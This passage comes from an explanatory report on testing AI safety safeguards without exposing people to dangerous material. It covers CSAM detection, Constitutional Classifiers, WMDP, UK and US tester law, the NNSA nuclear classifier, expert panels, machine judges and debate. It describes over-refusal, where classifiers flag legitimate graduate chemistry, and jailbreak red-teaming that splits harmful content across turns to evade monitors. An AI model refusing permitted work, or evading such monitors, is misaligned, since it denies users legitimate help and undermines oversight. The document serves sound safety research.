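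When the five examples came from public photographs instead, the model scored only 43.4% on the police pictures, compared with 69.3% in the equivalent test on public ones. An earlier room model, from *Leveraging self-supervised learning for scene classification in child sexual abuse imagery*, had scored 36.7%. The drop is likely because, as officers had already noticed, bedrooms in the public dataset tend to look "magazine-like". Poor light, clutter and poverty are rarer in pictures that people choose to publish. About thirty real examples at a time seem to have made up much of the difference, but someone allowed to view the material had to supply them.

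A room is also weak evidence of a crime. Coelho and colleagues used their room model to separate abuse images from others in the Federal Police dataset, again with five examples of each, and it was right 65.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ernesto and colleagues later trained a final model on the numbers the same room model produced for police images, and reached 85.7%. The tests differ in other ways, but most of the improvement probably came from the real training material. *Attention over scene graphs* tries to get more from the room by turning each picture into a network of objects and the relations between them. The network captures how the objects are arranged, but still leaves out whatever the object detector did not recognise.

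Age estimation raises the separate problem of consent. Developers often train on children's photographs copied from the web, and even when the photographs are lawful, nobody may have agreed to share them for this purpose. In 2022 the AiLECS Lab, run by Monash University and the Australian Federal Police, began asking adults to donate photographs of themselves as children. Monash University's *Crowdsourcing to combat child abuse* explains that the pictures would teach models to recognise children in "safe" situations, as a step towards identifying unsafe ones. The Council of Europe's *Australia*, a short notice about the campaign, gives a target of 100,000 pictures. According to the Australian Federal Police's *AFP launches call to action to help combat child sexual abuse*, Monash holds the pictures in de-identified form and contributors can withdraw them later.

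The donors' consent is an advantage over copying from the web, but requiring it also limits what the collection contains. Nobody under 18 can contribute, so a picture of a three-year-old must be at least fifteen years old, with the clothes, furniture and cameras of its time. The campaign asked for happy pictures, which are often posed and well lit, while the children in abuse images may be frightened or turned away from the camera. A model trained on the donated pictures might detect most of the children in a suspect's holiday albums but miss many of those in abuse images.

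### Examples written from rules

A language model can write the training examples when the material is text, which is mostly not an option for pictures. Anthropic used this approach for classifiers that stop its Claude chatbots from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a list of rules in ordinary language, which they call a constitution. It sets out permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and restricted content, such as advice on acquiring controlled chemicals.

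A language model without safety training then writes questions covering each rule, and both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Software produces more examples by translating and rephrasing these, and by disguising them in ways people have used to get past safeguards. The team adds ordinary, harmless conversations and trains the classifiers on everything. Because the labels come from the rules, nobody has to read a dangerous answer to label it. If a new threat appears, the team can write another rule and generate more examples.

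The method spares people from reading the material but still creates some of it. A model that writes convincing answers about weapons has produced an information hazard, which the company has to keep secure. Using the method for CSAM would mean generating illegal images, so it cannot solve the image company's problem.

The first version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable, but it stood up well to attack. Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a method that would get the guarded chatbot to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people tried seriously, for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. A language model graded their reports against a checklist and found none that had obtained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. A later version, trained on rules about chemical weapons, refused only 0.38 percentage points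 more traffic than the chatbot did without it and added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. It stopped 95% of a large set of automated attacks, while the chatbot's own training stopped 14%.

The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which contains graduate-level science. Most people never ask anything like a GPQA question, so the average over all traffic barely reflects these errors, but a working chemist might run into them every day. One would expect this pattern if the classifiers had partly learned to treat advanced chemistry as dangerous in itself.

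A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that testers had found exchanges in which the question and the answer each looked harmless to a classifier that read it alone. They replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. This resisted attacks better but took 50% more computing to run, so they added a first filter that needs little computing. In the final design, this filter is a probe, a simple formula applied to the chatbot's internal activity while it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

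| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious failures per 100,000 attacks | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier screening for a larger one | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe screening for a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

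The clearest gain is in computing cost, which fell about fortyfold between the second system and the last. The failure rates are based on very few failures. Testers found one in about 198,000 attempts against the final system and would have expected fewer than two at the previous system's rate, so luck could easily explain the difference. The new design probably accounts for little of the fall in refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues highlight, from the 0.38% reported by Sharma and colleagues to the final 0.05%, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. The final rate includes correct refusals, so false alarms made up at most 500 in every million exchanges.

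The probe and the larger classifier work well together because they tend to make different mistakes. Both estimate the same thing, so a confident score from one can make up for a low score from the other. By contrast, overlapping misses were an advantage for the age and explicit-content detectors, because the system flagged material only when both returned a positive result.

Developers can also use rules to generate many boundary cases, which collections of real examples often lack. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a freely available classifier trained on about 1.26 million examples that its makers generated from a constitution. Of these, 35.0% are harmful, 47.9% are harmless examples written to fall just on the permitted side of a rule, and the rest are ordinary harmless requests. For a classifier of graduate chemistry, that balance seems much more sensible than adding more and more harmful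 examples. But the boundary is only where the rule writers imagined it, so a kind of misuse that none of them thought of will have no examples on either side.

Machine-written text also differs from human writing in vocabulary and structure. According to *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (2025), classifiers trained on such text may learn to rely on those differences, and so may be less confident about real text. Writing both the harmful and the harmless examples with the same model, as Sharma and colleagues did, should make those differences less useful to the classifier. But this method can't supply the slang, half-finished sentences and private references of people who are actually planning harm, which the model may never have encountered. And if the model is wrong about what would work, it may write a useless recipe when asked for a harmful example, and the classifier will learn to block it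 as dangerous.

### Questions about neighbouring knowledge

Besides deciding which conversations to block, a developer may want to measure a model's knowledge of weapons. If the test asked directly how to make them, its answer key would be a manual. At a time when companies mostly kept such tests private, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that were meant to measure dangerous knowledge without containing it. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop.

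Specialists first worked out how somebody might use a language model to prepare an attack. They then sorted the relevant knowledge into material that is safe for everyone, material too dangerous to publish, and material in between, and wrote their questions from this middle group. Some questions concern precursors, meaning work a person would need to understand before attempting the dangerous step. Others concern topics close to the dangerous one, or single components of a weapon. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed anything sensitive or subject to export controls.

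Li and colleagues conclude that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They do not take a high score alone as showing that a model is dangerous, because the model may still be unable to put its knowledge together in the right order.

WMDP is also meant to test unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. The WMDP paper's own method disrupts the model's internal activity on hazardous text and is designed to preserve it on harmless text. A successful method lowers the WMDP score while leaving scores on general exams such as MMLU nearly unchanged. After unlearning, however, a low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. A person who has never learned the precursors is unlikely to know the later steps, but a language model picks up facts from scattered documents and need not learn them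 in order. Removing the neighbouring knowledge might therefore leave some of the dangerous knowledge in place, and the benchmark has no questions that would detect it.

The benchmark was later used mainly in unlearning research. *ICCU* (2026) still used it two years later, in a version with 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. The total of 3,668 is smaller than Li and colleagues first announced, and more than half the questions are about computer security. If a developer reports one average over the whole set, a model could improve a good deal on the biology questions without changing the average much.

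The team deliberately added nothing about releasing a pathogen beyond what the questions on historical attacks already covered, and left out other areas of biology that they thought unsafe to list in public. The questions are also multiple choice, and picking the right answer from four doesn't require planning an experiment or noticing why it has gone wrong. Help with those tasks may be what an inexperienced attacker needs most, and separate tests on practical work are needed to find out whether scores predict that kind of help. Because the questions are public, a developer can train a model on them, by accident or otherwise, and raise its score without making it more capable.

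Li and colleagues also recognised that defenders need much of the knowledge that unlearning removes, especially in computer security. They suggested that companies give the public the altered model and keep the original for approved users, such as virologists and security professionals.

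## The case for authorised experts who look at the real material

A filtered image generator's failure to draw a child wearing glasses doesn't tell its developer whether it can make CSAM, unless the developer knows how similar the two tasks are. People who favour authorised testing argue that somebody has to run the real test at least occasionally, if only to find out how reliable the lawful tests are. They would rather have a few vetted people run it under strict conditions before release than leave offenders to find out afterwards what the model can do.

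Governments already make exceptions like this for other dangerous materials. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each member country keep up to a tonne of the most dangerous agents for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes, since it is hard to be sure a gas mask works without testing it against real gas. The comparison is imperfect because a synthetic abuse image that uses a real child's face arguably wrongs that child as soon as it exists, while nerve agent in a sealed flask hurts nobody.

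The amount of illegal material a test creates depends on what the testers want to know. If they only want to know whether a generator can make CSAM, they can stop at the first illegal image. Measuring how often it does so takes many more attempts. To estimate a true rate of 10% to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, they need about 860 attempts, which would produce about 86 illegal images. A generator with good safeguards would produce few or none. But even 3,000 attempts with no illegal images would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.1% for requests like the ones tested. At a rate of 0.1%, a million attempts by offenders would still produce about 1,000 illegal images.

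### Britain's power to authorise testers

Offenders take freely available image models, train them further on abuse images or on photographs of one particular child, and sell the results. British law already banned the images but not the adapted models. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply anything "made or adapted" for creating CSAM, including an online service, with a maximum sentence of five years. The UK Government's factsheet on the law, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), mentions a web page that linked to models reproducing the likenesses of 128 named victims.

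The offence could catch a careful tester, although according to the factsheet it will not criminalise AI developers, because it targets people who optimise models for abuse. A company that plans to let anyone download its model would want to know how easily an offender could adapt it. The direct way to find out is to adapt the model, which the Act forbids. The Act includes defences for preventing crime, for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom's online safety work. A company could argue that it was preventing crime, but it would have to prove this in court after prosecutors had charged somebody. If the adapted model produced an image, older laws against making such images would also apply.

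Sections 111 and 112 address this by letting the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The defence can cover the new offence and other listed offences, including making indecent photographs of children, possessing extreme pornography and creating fake intimate pictures of adults. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that ministers also wanted testers to be able to check whether a system gives advice on grooming.

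The Act allows testing for two purposes: to investigate whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and to find out whether anybody could use it to do so. Both purposes concern generators, so a firm that made images to train or score a separate detector would probably fall outside the defence, though it could presumably test a filter built into the generator.

The Act sets no limits on who may receive an authorisation. The government's announcement of the plan, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* says the Home Office could also authorise officials in its own or another department. AISI expects the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations".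 Including the foundation would bring in analysts who may recognise a victim's face, which a developer's staff are unlikely to do.

Ministers have promised strict conditions but have said little so far about what they will be. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, Hanson tells the House of Lords that testing would be subject to "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards". The government also said it would bring together experts in AI and child safety to help design the safeguards, which are meant to protect sensitive data, stop illegal images from leaking and look after the researchers. The regulations may attach conditions to each authorisation, require testers to pay fees, and allow the Secretary of State to suspend or withdraw permission.

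The Home Office memorandum acknowledges that an authorised tester might seriously breach the safety conditions. The regulations can make this a crime, but punishable only by a fine. A large AI company might not worry much about a fine, but it probably would worry about losing its authorisation and the legal protection that comes with it. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but neither will vote on individual authorisations, which the memorandum calls "essentially a contractual or regulatory process".

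One minister will authorise testers for the whole of the United Kingdom. The Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) reports the UK government's argument that separate powers in Scotland could lead to different criteria and safeguards, and leave testers unsure of the law. A Scottish committee replied that two governments can also achieve consistency by coordinating their rules. A single regime is simpler for testers, but if the Home Office is wrong about what makes a good test, every authorised tester in the country may have to follow the same flawed approach.

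DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026 but that only certain provisions took effect on 29 June. These included the power to create the testing defence but not the image-generator offence, which the official text still listed as awaiting a start date in August. A tester is protected only if Parliament approves regulations under that power and the Secretary of State then grants the tester an authorisation. Without both, making an illegal image in a test is still a crime, as it was before the Act.

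### Permission without a duty to test

Companies will be free to ignore the British scheme even when it is working. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, complained in March 2026 that the defence was "permission, not obligation". Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) covers the debate on her amendment, which would have required companies to assess whether their systems could create CSAM and to reduce any risk they found within 14 days. The NSPCC, a children's charity, had also called for compulsory testing, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* (2025).

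Hanson had earlier objected that such a duty would put unmanageable burdens on Ofcom and the National Crime Agency, and would create legal uncertainty by duplicating the Online Safety Act. In March he asked Kidron to withdraw her amendment in favour of a government one that would bring more AI services under that Act. Kidron replied that officials could not tell her that the government's version would cover image generators and other general models. The Lords rejected her amendment by 145 votes to 121 (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026).

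Another peer raised a practical difficulty with compulsory assessments. If companies assess themselves, somebody must decide what counts as adequate and what happens to a company that submits a superficial assessment. This seems a good reason to write a standard rather than leave testing voluntary. The companies that volunteer will probably be those that already take the problem seriously, so a voluntary scheme could produce reassuring results while revealing very little about the worst generators.

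Compulsory testing before release wouldn't reach every dangerous model either. AISI accepts that checks on the original model cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly when people can download it and run it on their own computers. An offender can adapt such a model after it has passed, and no authorised tester will check the new version. Testers could try adapting the model themselves, which would at least give the company some idea of how long its safeguards would last.

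### American law and the proposed safe harbour

US federal law has no exception for testing AI models. The nearest thing is a defence to possessing CSAM, for someone who had fewer than three images, promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, and let nobody else see them. That might help an employee who comes across one illegal image during a lawful test, but not a red team that set out to make dozens. It also doesn't apply to the separate crime of producing the material.

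Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, argues that Congress should create a narrow safe harbour, which would protect people from liability when they test models in good faith. Without one, individual employees would bear the legal risk of testing, even if no sensible prosecutor would charge a company for trying to make its product safer. They would have to trust that all present and future prosecutors were sensible, and company lawyers are unlikely to approve a test on that basis.

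The protection has to be narrow because an offender caught with illegal images may well claim to be a researcher. Congress could follow Britain and have an official approve each tester in advance. Approved testers would know they were protected, but small firms and academics might wait a long time for approval or never get it. Alternatively, Congress could write the conditions into the statute and protect anyone who met them. More people could then test, but they might not know whether they had met the conditions until somebody took them to court.

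Protection from federal prosecution would not be enough. States have their own laws against CSAM, and federal law allows victims to sue for damages, which matters if a test produces the likeness of a real child. Arkansas has an exception for testing in its law on AI-made abuse imagery, but a state cannot exempt anyone from federal law, so a company that made CSAM during a test there would still risk federal prosecution.

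The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a bill introduced by Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim in 2025, deals with an earlier stage, the screening of training data for CSAM. It would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidance on this screening, and would limit the liability of developers who followed it. Developers may well need that protection, since a search for illegal images can leave them knowingly holding some. But clean training data does not guarantee a safe generator, so testing what the generator can produce would still be necessary. If the bill hasn't passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

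### Liability for releasing an unsafe model

A developer that avoids testing may run a different kind of legal risk. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026), in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, asked who could be criminally liable under German law when a user makes CSAM with somebody else's model. Two computer scientists wrote a basic scenario and varied it, for instance by turning a downloadable model into an online service. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars analysed the scenarios, each pair working separately, and then settled their disagreements through discussion.

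They concluded that the user would be the main offender but that the person responsible for the model might be guilty of aiding and abetting. German criminal law applies only to individuals, so that person could be an independent developer, a researcher or a company's legal representative. Prosecutors would have to prove intent, but knowingly accepting the risk that people will misuse the model may be enough. A conviction would be unlikely if the provider had state-of-the-art safeguards that reduced the risk to a tolerable level, and easier to obtain if its safeguards were missing or outdated.

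Terms of use that forbid CSAM would not protect the provider, and might even help the prosecution by showing that the provider had foreseen the problem. The provider of an online service has to keep its safeguards up to date whenever a user makes a request, while for a downloadable model the time that matters is the download, which may come long after release. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues therefore recommend online services over downloadable models, and warn researchers that permanent archives can make an old, unsafe version impossible to correct or remove.

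This gives a developer a good reason to test its safeguards, and the study recommends red teaming as one way to do it. But its legal analysis covers images made by users. German law exempts some possession of CSAM in the course of official or professional duties, but whether that exemption would protect a red team that makes its own images is a separate question. A cautious developer could worry about being prosecuted for testing as well as for failing to test.

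The risk of prosecution is hard to judge. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending criminal case against an AI provider, and other German lawyers may read the law differently. They cite a precedent from 1998, when a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year prison sentence because customers had used the service to reach CSAM. A higher court overturned the conviction, but German providers had no law that settled the matter until 2007.

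### Taking the model to the material

When a test produces an illegal image, the testers have to store it or delete it. If they store it, somebody may steal or leak it, along with the request that produced it, which would be useful to offenders. If they delete it immediately, nobody can later check whether they judged it correctly. A secure facility is a compromise that keeps the image in one place, where other authorised people can examine it.

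American criminal courts already work this way. Since 2006, federal law has required CSAM in a criminal case to remain in the custody of the government or the court. The defence cannot have a copy, but its experts must have ample opportunity to examine the material at a government facility. This is inconvenient for the defence, which is probably why the law spells out its right to adequate access. The arrangement shows that a second expert can challenge the first's conclusions without anyone making another copy.

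A model can be sent to the restricted material in place of a person. *The Data Airlock* (2020), by Gregory Rolan, Janis Dalins and Campbell Wilson, describes a system for "eyes-off" data science that grew out of Australian research with the police. An outside developer submits a model, the operator runs it on the restricted files in a secure system, and the developer receives the results without seeing the files. For a classifier, the results might be just its precision and recall. The organisation that holds the files needs people who may lawfully label them, but the developer's engineers need no permission to view anything. The first version served a single organisation, and its designers set out what a second version would need to connect several.

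Engineers who cannot view the material have more trouble finding out why a classifier fails. If it misses 40% of the images in one group, they would normally open some of the misses and notice, say, that most were dark. With only a score, they have to guess. An authorised analyst inside the facility could look through the misses and describe the pattern in words, which is slower but often good enough. The analyst would need to know what sort of description an engineer can use, so some training in machine learning would help.

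Scores can also reveal more than the operator intends. If a developer submits two versions of a classifier that differ on only one picture, the change in score reveals that picture's label. A more ordinary danger is that a developer will keep submitting small changes and retaining those that raise the score, until the classifier works better on those pictures than on new ones. The operator can limit submissions, round the scores and periodically replace some of the pictures. The operator has a harder decision if the developer also wants to train the model inside the facility, because the finished model might contain traces of the pictures and may have to stay there.

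### A classifier for nuclear secrets

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, faced a similar problem, except that each had information it could not show the other. The NNSA knew which questions would worry a weapons expert but could not share its secrets. Anthropic had many real conversations with its Claude chatbots but could not give users' private messages to the government. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025) describes how the two built a classifier despite these restrictions.

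After testing Claude for nuclear risks for about a year, NNSA experts wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than subjects such as nuclear power, medicine or arms control. The list was not too sensitive for Anthropic's staff to read, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier. Anthropic and the NNSA tested the classifier on several hundred invented prompts so that neither had to reveal its own data. It caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96%.

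The classifier's perfect result on harmless prompts is encouraging but much weaker than it sounds, because the test included few of them. The classifier missed 5.2% of the dangerous prompts, and these misses made up about 4% of the whole set, so roughly three quarters of the prompts must have been dangerous. On a real chatbot, only a tiny proportion of prompts would be dangerous. If the set contained 300 prompts, only about 75 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flagged 4% of harmless nuclear questions would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 75 right.

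When Anthropic began running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, it caught harmful prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running. It also flagged some harmless conversations when events in the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons. A further review that considered flagged conversations together identified these as false alarms. Tests using prompts invented when there was no such news could easily have missed this problem.

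The partnership let government experts influence the classifier without sending Anthropic a collection of dangerous answers. But some questions may look harmless to anyone who lacks classified knowledge, and a list explaining why they are dangerous might have to be classified too. The classifier has to work without that part of the experts' knowledge. Outsiders can read the reported percentages but cannot check whether the experts chose the right warning signs or labelled the prompts correctly.

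### Panels of biologists

No single agency holds the dangerous knowledge in biology, so developers and research groups recruit panels of scientists. Panel members may write test questions, answer them to show how well people do, try to extract dangerous help from a chatbot, or grade its answers. It is better if different people do these jobs, because an expert who has written a question usually thinks the intended answer is obvious and may not notice that a colleague could reasonably give a different answer.

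The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published in 2025, has 322 questions, many with pictures, about practical problems in virology laboratories. Specialists wrote the questions and other specialists reviewed them. Virologists with internet access then answered questions matched to their own areas and got 22.1% right on average. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. The researchers kept the full set of questions private, partly because the knowledge is sensitive and partly because a model could otherwise learn the answers.

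The experts' low score makes their disagreement with the question writers look larger than it was, because each question lists several statements and a person has to identify every true one to receive any credit. Somebody who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time, independently, would get a question with five statements entirely right only about 22% of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). Still, the experts differed from the answer key on about a quarter of the statements, which is a lot for specialists working in their own field. Some of this is probably because the questions are difficult, and some may be because laboratories do the same job in different ways.

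OpenAI's tests show a similar spread. In one, 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience answered 108 open-ended questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment. The median scientist scored 42%, and the group's consensus answers scored 54%. For another, described in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI asked scientists to write down unpublished procedures they had used, then built questions around mistakes in them. Twelve other experts tried the questions, and the 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. Asking one biologist whether a chatbot's advice would work is therefore a rather unreliable way to label it.

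Trial organisers restrict access according to what participants already know. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students, scored under rules drawn up with the biosafety consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Some of the experts could use a version of GPT-4 that would answer dangerous questions directly. The students got only the ordinary version, because they had more to learn from the other one. This precaution was sensible, but it made the trial less informative about people with some training and much to learn, who worry biosecurity specialists most.

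When experts grade a chatbot's answers as dangerous or harmless, a high rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two biologists read the same 1,000 answers and each marks 50 as dangerous. If they agree on 95% of the answers, 25 were marked by both and 50 by only one. They agreed on only a third of the 75 answers that at least one of them marked as dangerous. Two people who each marked 5% of the answers at random would agree on about 90.5% of them. A developer should therefore report how often the experts agreed on the answers that at least one of them marked as dangerous.

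Discussion can settle many disagreements, as it did among the German lawyers, but it helps to record each expert's verdict first. Otherwise the most senior or confident person may persuade the others, and their agreement will look like several independent judgments. Small panels are especially vulnerable because their members often trained in the same few laboratories or worked for the same government programmes. They may all dismiss a method that nobody in their circle has used, and adding another member of it wouldn't help much.

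Outsiders can catch such mistakes in a public test. Humanity's Last Exam is a large collection of very difficult questions written by specialists, most of which anyone can read. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse compared the exam's chemistry and biology answers with published research, and estimated that about 29% of them conflicted with the evidence. The exam's organisers then reviewed questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found that experts disputed about 18% of them. Both figures are high for questions that had already passed expert review.

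Nobody outside a closed panel could have done this with a secret test of weapons knowledge. A developer can get part of the benefit by asking a second group of cleared experts, preferably from another country or a different branch of biology, to mark a sample of the same answers without seeing the first group's verdicts. The second group would have to read some dangerous material, so a few more people might leak it. That risk seems justified when a company is using the test to decide whether to release a model to millions of people.

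## The case for machine judges that spare people from looking

Even a well-run panel of biologists has to read the dangerous answers. Supporters of machine judges would give most of that reading to AI models. People write the rule, a model applies it to each item, and staff see only the verdict, a short description or the totals for a whole test. This protects moderators from the trauma of watching footage that a model can process alone, and it prevents contractors from copying protocols they never see.

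Supporters also expect a machine's verdicts to be better in some ways. Thousands of moderators in several countries will read the same rule differently, and they need retraining whenever it changes. A company can give one model the new rule and have it recheck last month's uploads by the next morning. In biology, a dozen cleared experts could never read a million chatbot answers, and the realistic alternative to a machine judge is often no review at all.

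### From a written rule to a verdict

Developers already use machine judgment to train chatbots. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which people wrote a short list of principles and a model did most of the work of applying them. The model drafted answers to harmful requests, criticised the drafts against a principle and rewrote them. Anthropic then trained it on the rewritten answers. Next, the model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better followed a principle. Anthropic used those choices to train a second model to score answers. It then trained the chatbot to produce answers that scored well. People still compared answers for helpfulness, but nobody had to label the harmful ones. Anthropic's later Constitutional Classifiers also rely on written rules.

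The same approach works for moderating user posts. Changing a conventional classifier's rule usually means collecting new labels, whereas a language model can read the new rule. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* presents open models built to classify content under a policy that the platform supplies with it. Other systems, like the one in *Case as Judge* (2026), consult a library of past decisions. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tests models that can use either a policy or past decisions. These models return a verdict with a probability, so a platform could set a threshold as it would for a conventional classifier.

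A model can even draft the policy. The system in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) takes a brief description of a subject, searches the web and writes a structured set of rules. In several subjects, its drafts were competitive with sections written by experts. People can still read and correct these drafts, and this is well worth doing when the rules are the only part of the process they will see in full.

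*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a division of labour in which models settle easy cases quickly and give human moderators reasons to consider in hard ones. A moderator who can't open the item may have no evidence except those reasons.

Chatbot companies also run machine judges on live conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that sends conversations about biology or cybersecurity to a slower reasoning model. The reasoning model classifies each answer using a written taxonomy of threats and blocks the high-risk ones. This happens in real time, so no person reads an answer before the system blocks it, although staff may later review some accounts.

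### Automated tests in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what safeguards it added. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes tests in which a simulated user gradually steers a conversation towards something harmful. Policy experts write the user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays the user. Anthropic then grades each conversation against a rubric for that type of risk. Because a model plays the user, nobody has to spend days pretending to be an offender in the child-safety tests.

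The model behaved appropriately in 84% (±6 points) of the child-safety conversations when testers reached it directly without product instructions, and in 100% with the instructions used on Claude.ai. Common Sense Media's *Making AI Safety Evaluations Smarter* criticizes most evaluations for calling the underlying model directly and so leaving out much of the real product. The 16-point difference here is far larger than the differences between recent Claude models.

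Anthropic's experts also read transcripts and learned how the new model had got worse, which the overall percentages didn't show. On single harmful requests, the model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give practical detail meant to reduce harm. Under the deliberately strict grading, many such answers counted as failures even when they discouraged drug use.

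In biology, a grader can be wrong about the science. Anthropic reports a test of whether a model can design DNA that gets past order screening. The company warns that the automatic scoring may pass designs that would not work and reject some valid ones, and it plans to drop the test. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of Anthropic's judgment of the model's chemical and biological risks, encourages the company to run more tests with people and to carry out independent risk assessments.

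The non-profit SecureBio tested whether GPT-6 Astra would refuse dangerous biology questions. According to OpenAI, the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. The refusals included "soft" ones, where a jury of models judged that the answer gave the user nothing of substance. SecureBio had noted in an earlier assessment that the answers that aren't refusals can vary a good deal in risk. The refusal rate therefore doesn't show whether the answers to the other 17% or so of requests were mildly unwise or dangerous.

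A developer can test such a grader by comparing it with experts on the same answers. In a 2025 test of how chatbots respond to children, three child-development psychologists rated a subset of the answers that a Qwen model had graded. Their agreement with the model had a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two biologists in the earlier example would have a kappa of about 0.47, because they agreed on 95% of answers but on only a third of those that either had marked as dangerous. The Qwen result is good, but the psychologists could lawfully and safely read everything they rated. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test annotated by parents and clinicians, also excludes explicit abuse material. Seven leading models had failure rates from 2% to 58% on it, so machine-run tests can at least separate very good systems from very bad ones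 on material that people can check.

### Judging a text without reading it

Researchers have studied a closely related problem, in which a judge must answer a question about a text that only the advisers can read. They hid ordinary texts from the judge to recreate the imbalance people might face when supervising AI systems that know more than they do.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used difficult comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The judge saw a question and two possible answers but not the story, so guessing would have scored 50%. In a debate, two copies of a language model read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They could quote the story, and software marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text exactly. In the comparison condition, a single adviser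 argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and answered the judge's questions.

| Judge | Question only | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the stories scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between a judge with no help and one with full access. With debate, human judges came even closer to the accuracy of people who could read the texts. Those readers scored 89% on questions of this difficulty in earlier work, and Khan and colleagues treat that score as a minimum for their own, slightly cleaner set.

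The single adviser helped the model judge little, and did more harm as it became more persuasive. When the researchers generated several arguments and kept the one most likely to persuade the judge, judges became more accurate with a debate but less accurate with a single adviser, because there was nobody to contradict a skilled adviser with the wrong answer.

Unfortunately, most machine judges work like the single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in that condition. A moderator who receives a label and the model's reasons for it is in this position too. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because a working machine judge would be wrong far less than half the time, so the moderator would usually be right to agree. But the moderator is there to catch the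 machine's errors, and advisers with wrong answers misled people in the experiment.

Newer experiments have produced more mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check, with one model proposing an answer and another criticising it. Debate beat a single adviser in three of five pairings of models. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the other two pairings, judges did much less checking once they had received a critique. A single critique gave most of the benefit, which would make the method cost less to run.

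*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models try to resolve their disagreement instead of arguing to win. Its formal analysis assumes that the judge will almost always accept an answer both models agree on, so the judge is very unlikely to catch a wrong answer they share. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured each judge's accuracy on the subject, then varied the judge while keeping the debater the same. People corrected their judgments through debate but weaker AI models did not, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to replace the human judge with another model.

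### When nobody may quote the evidence

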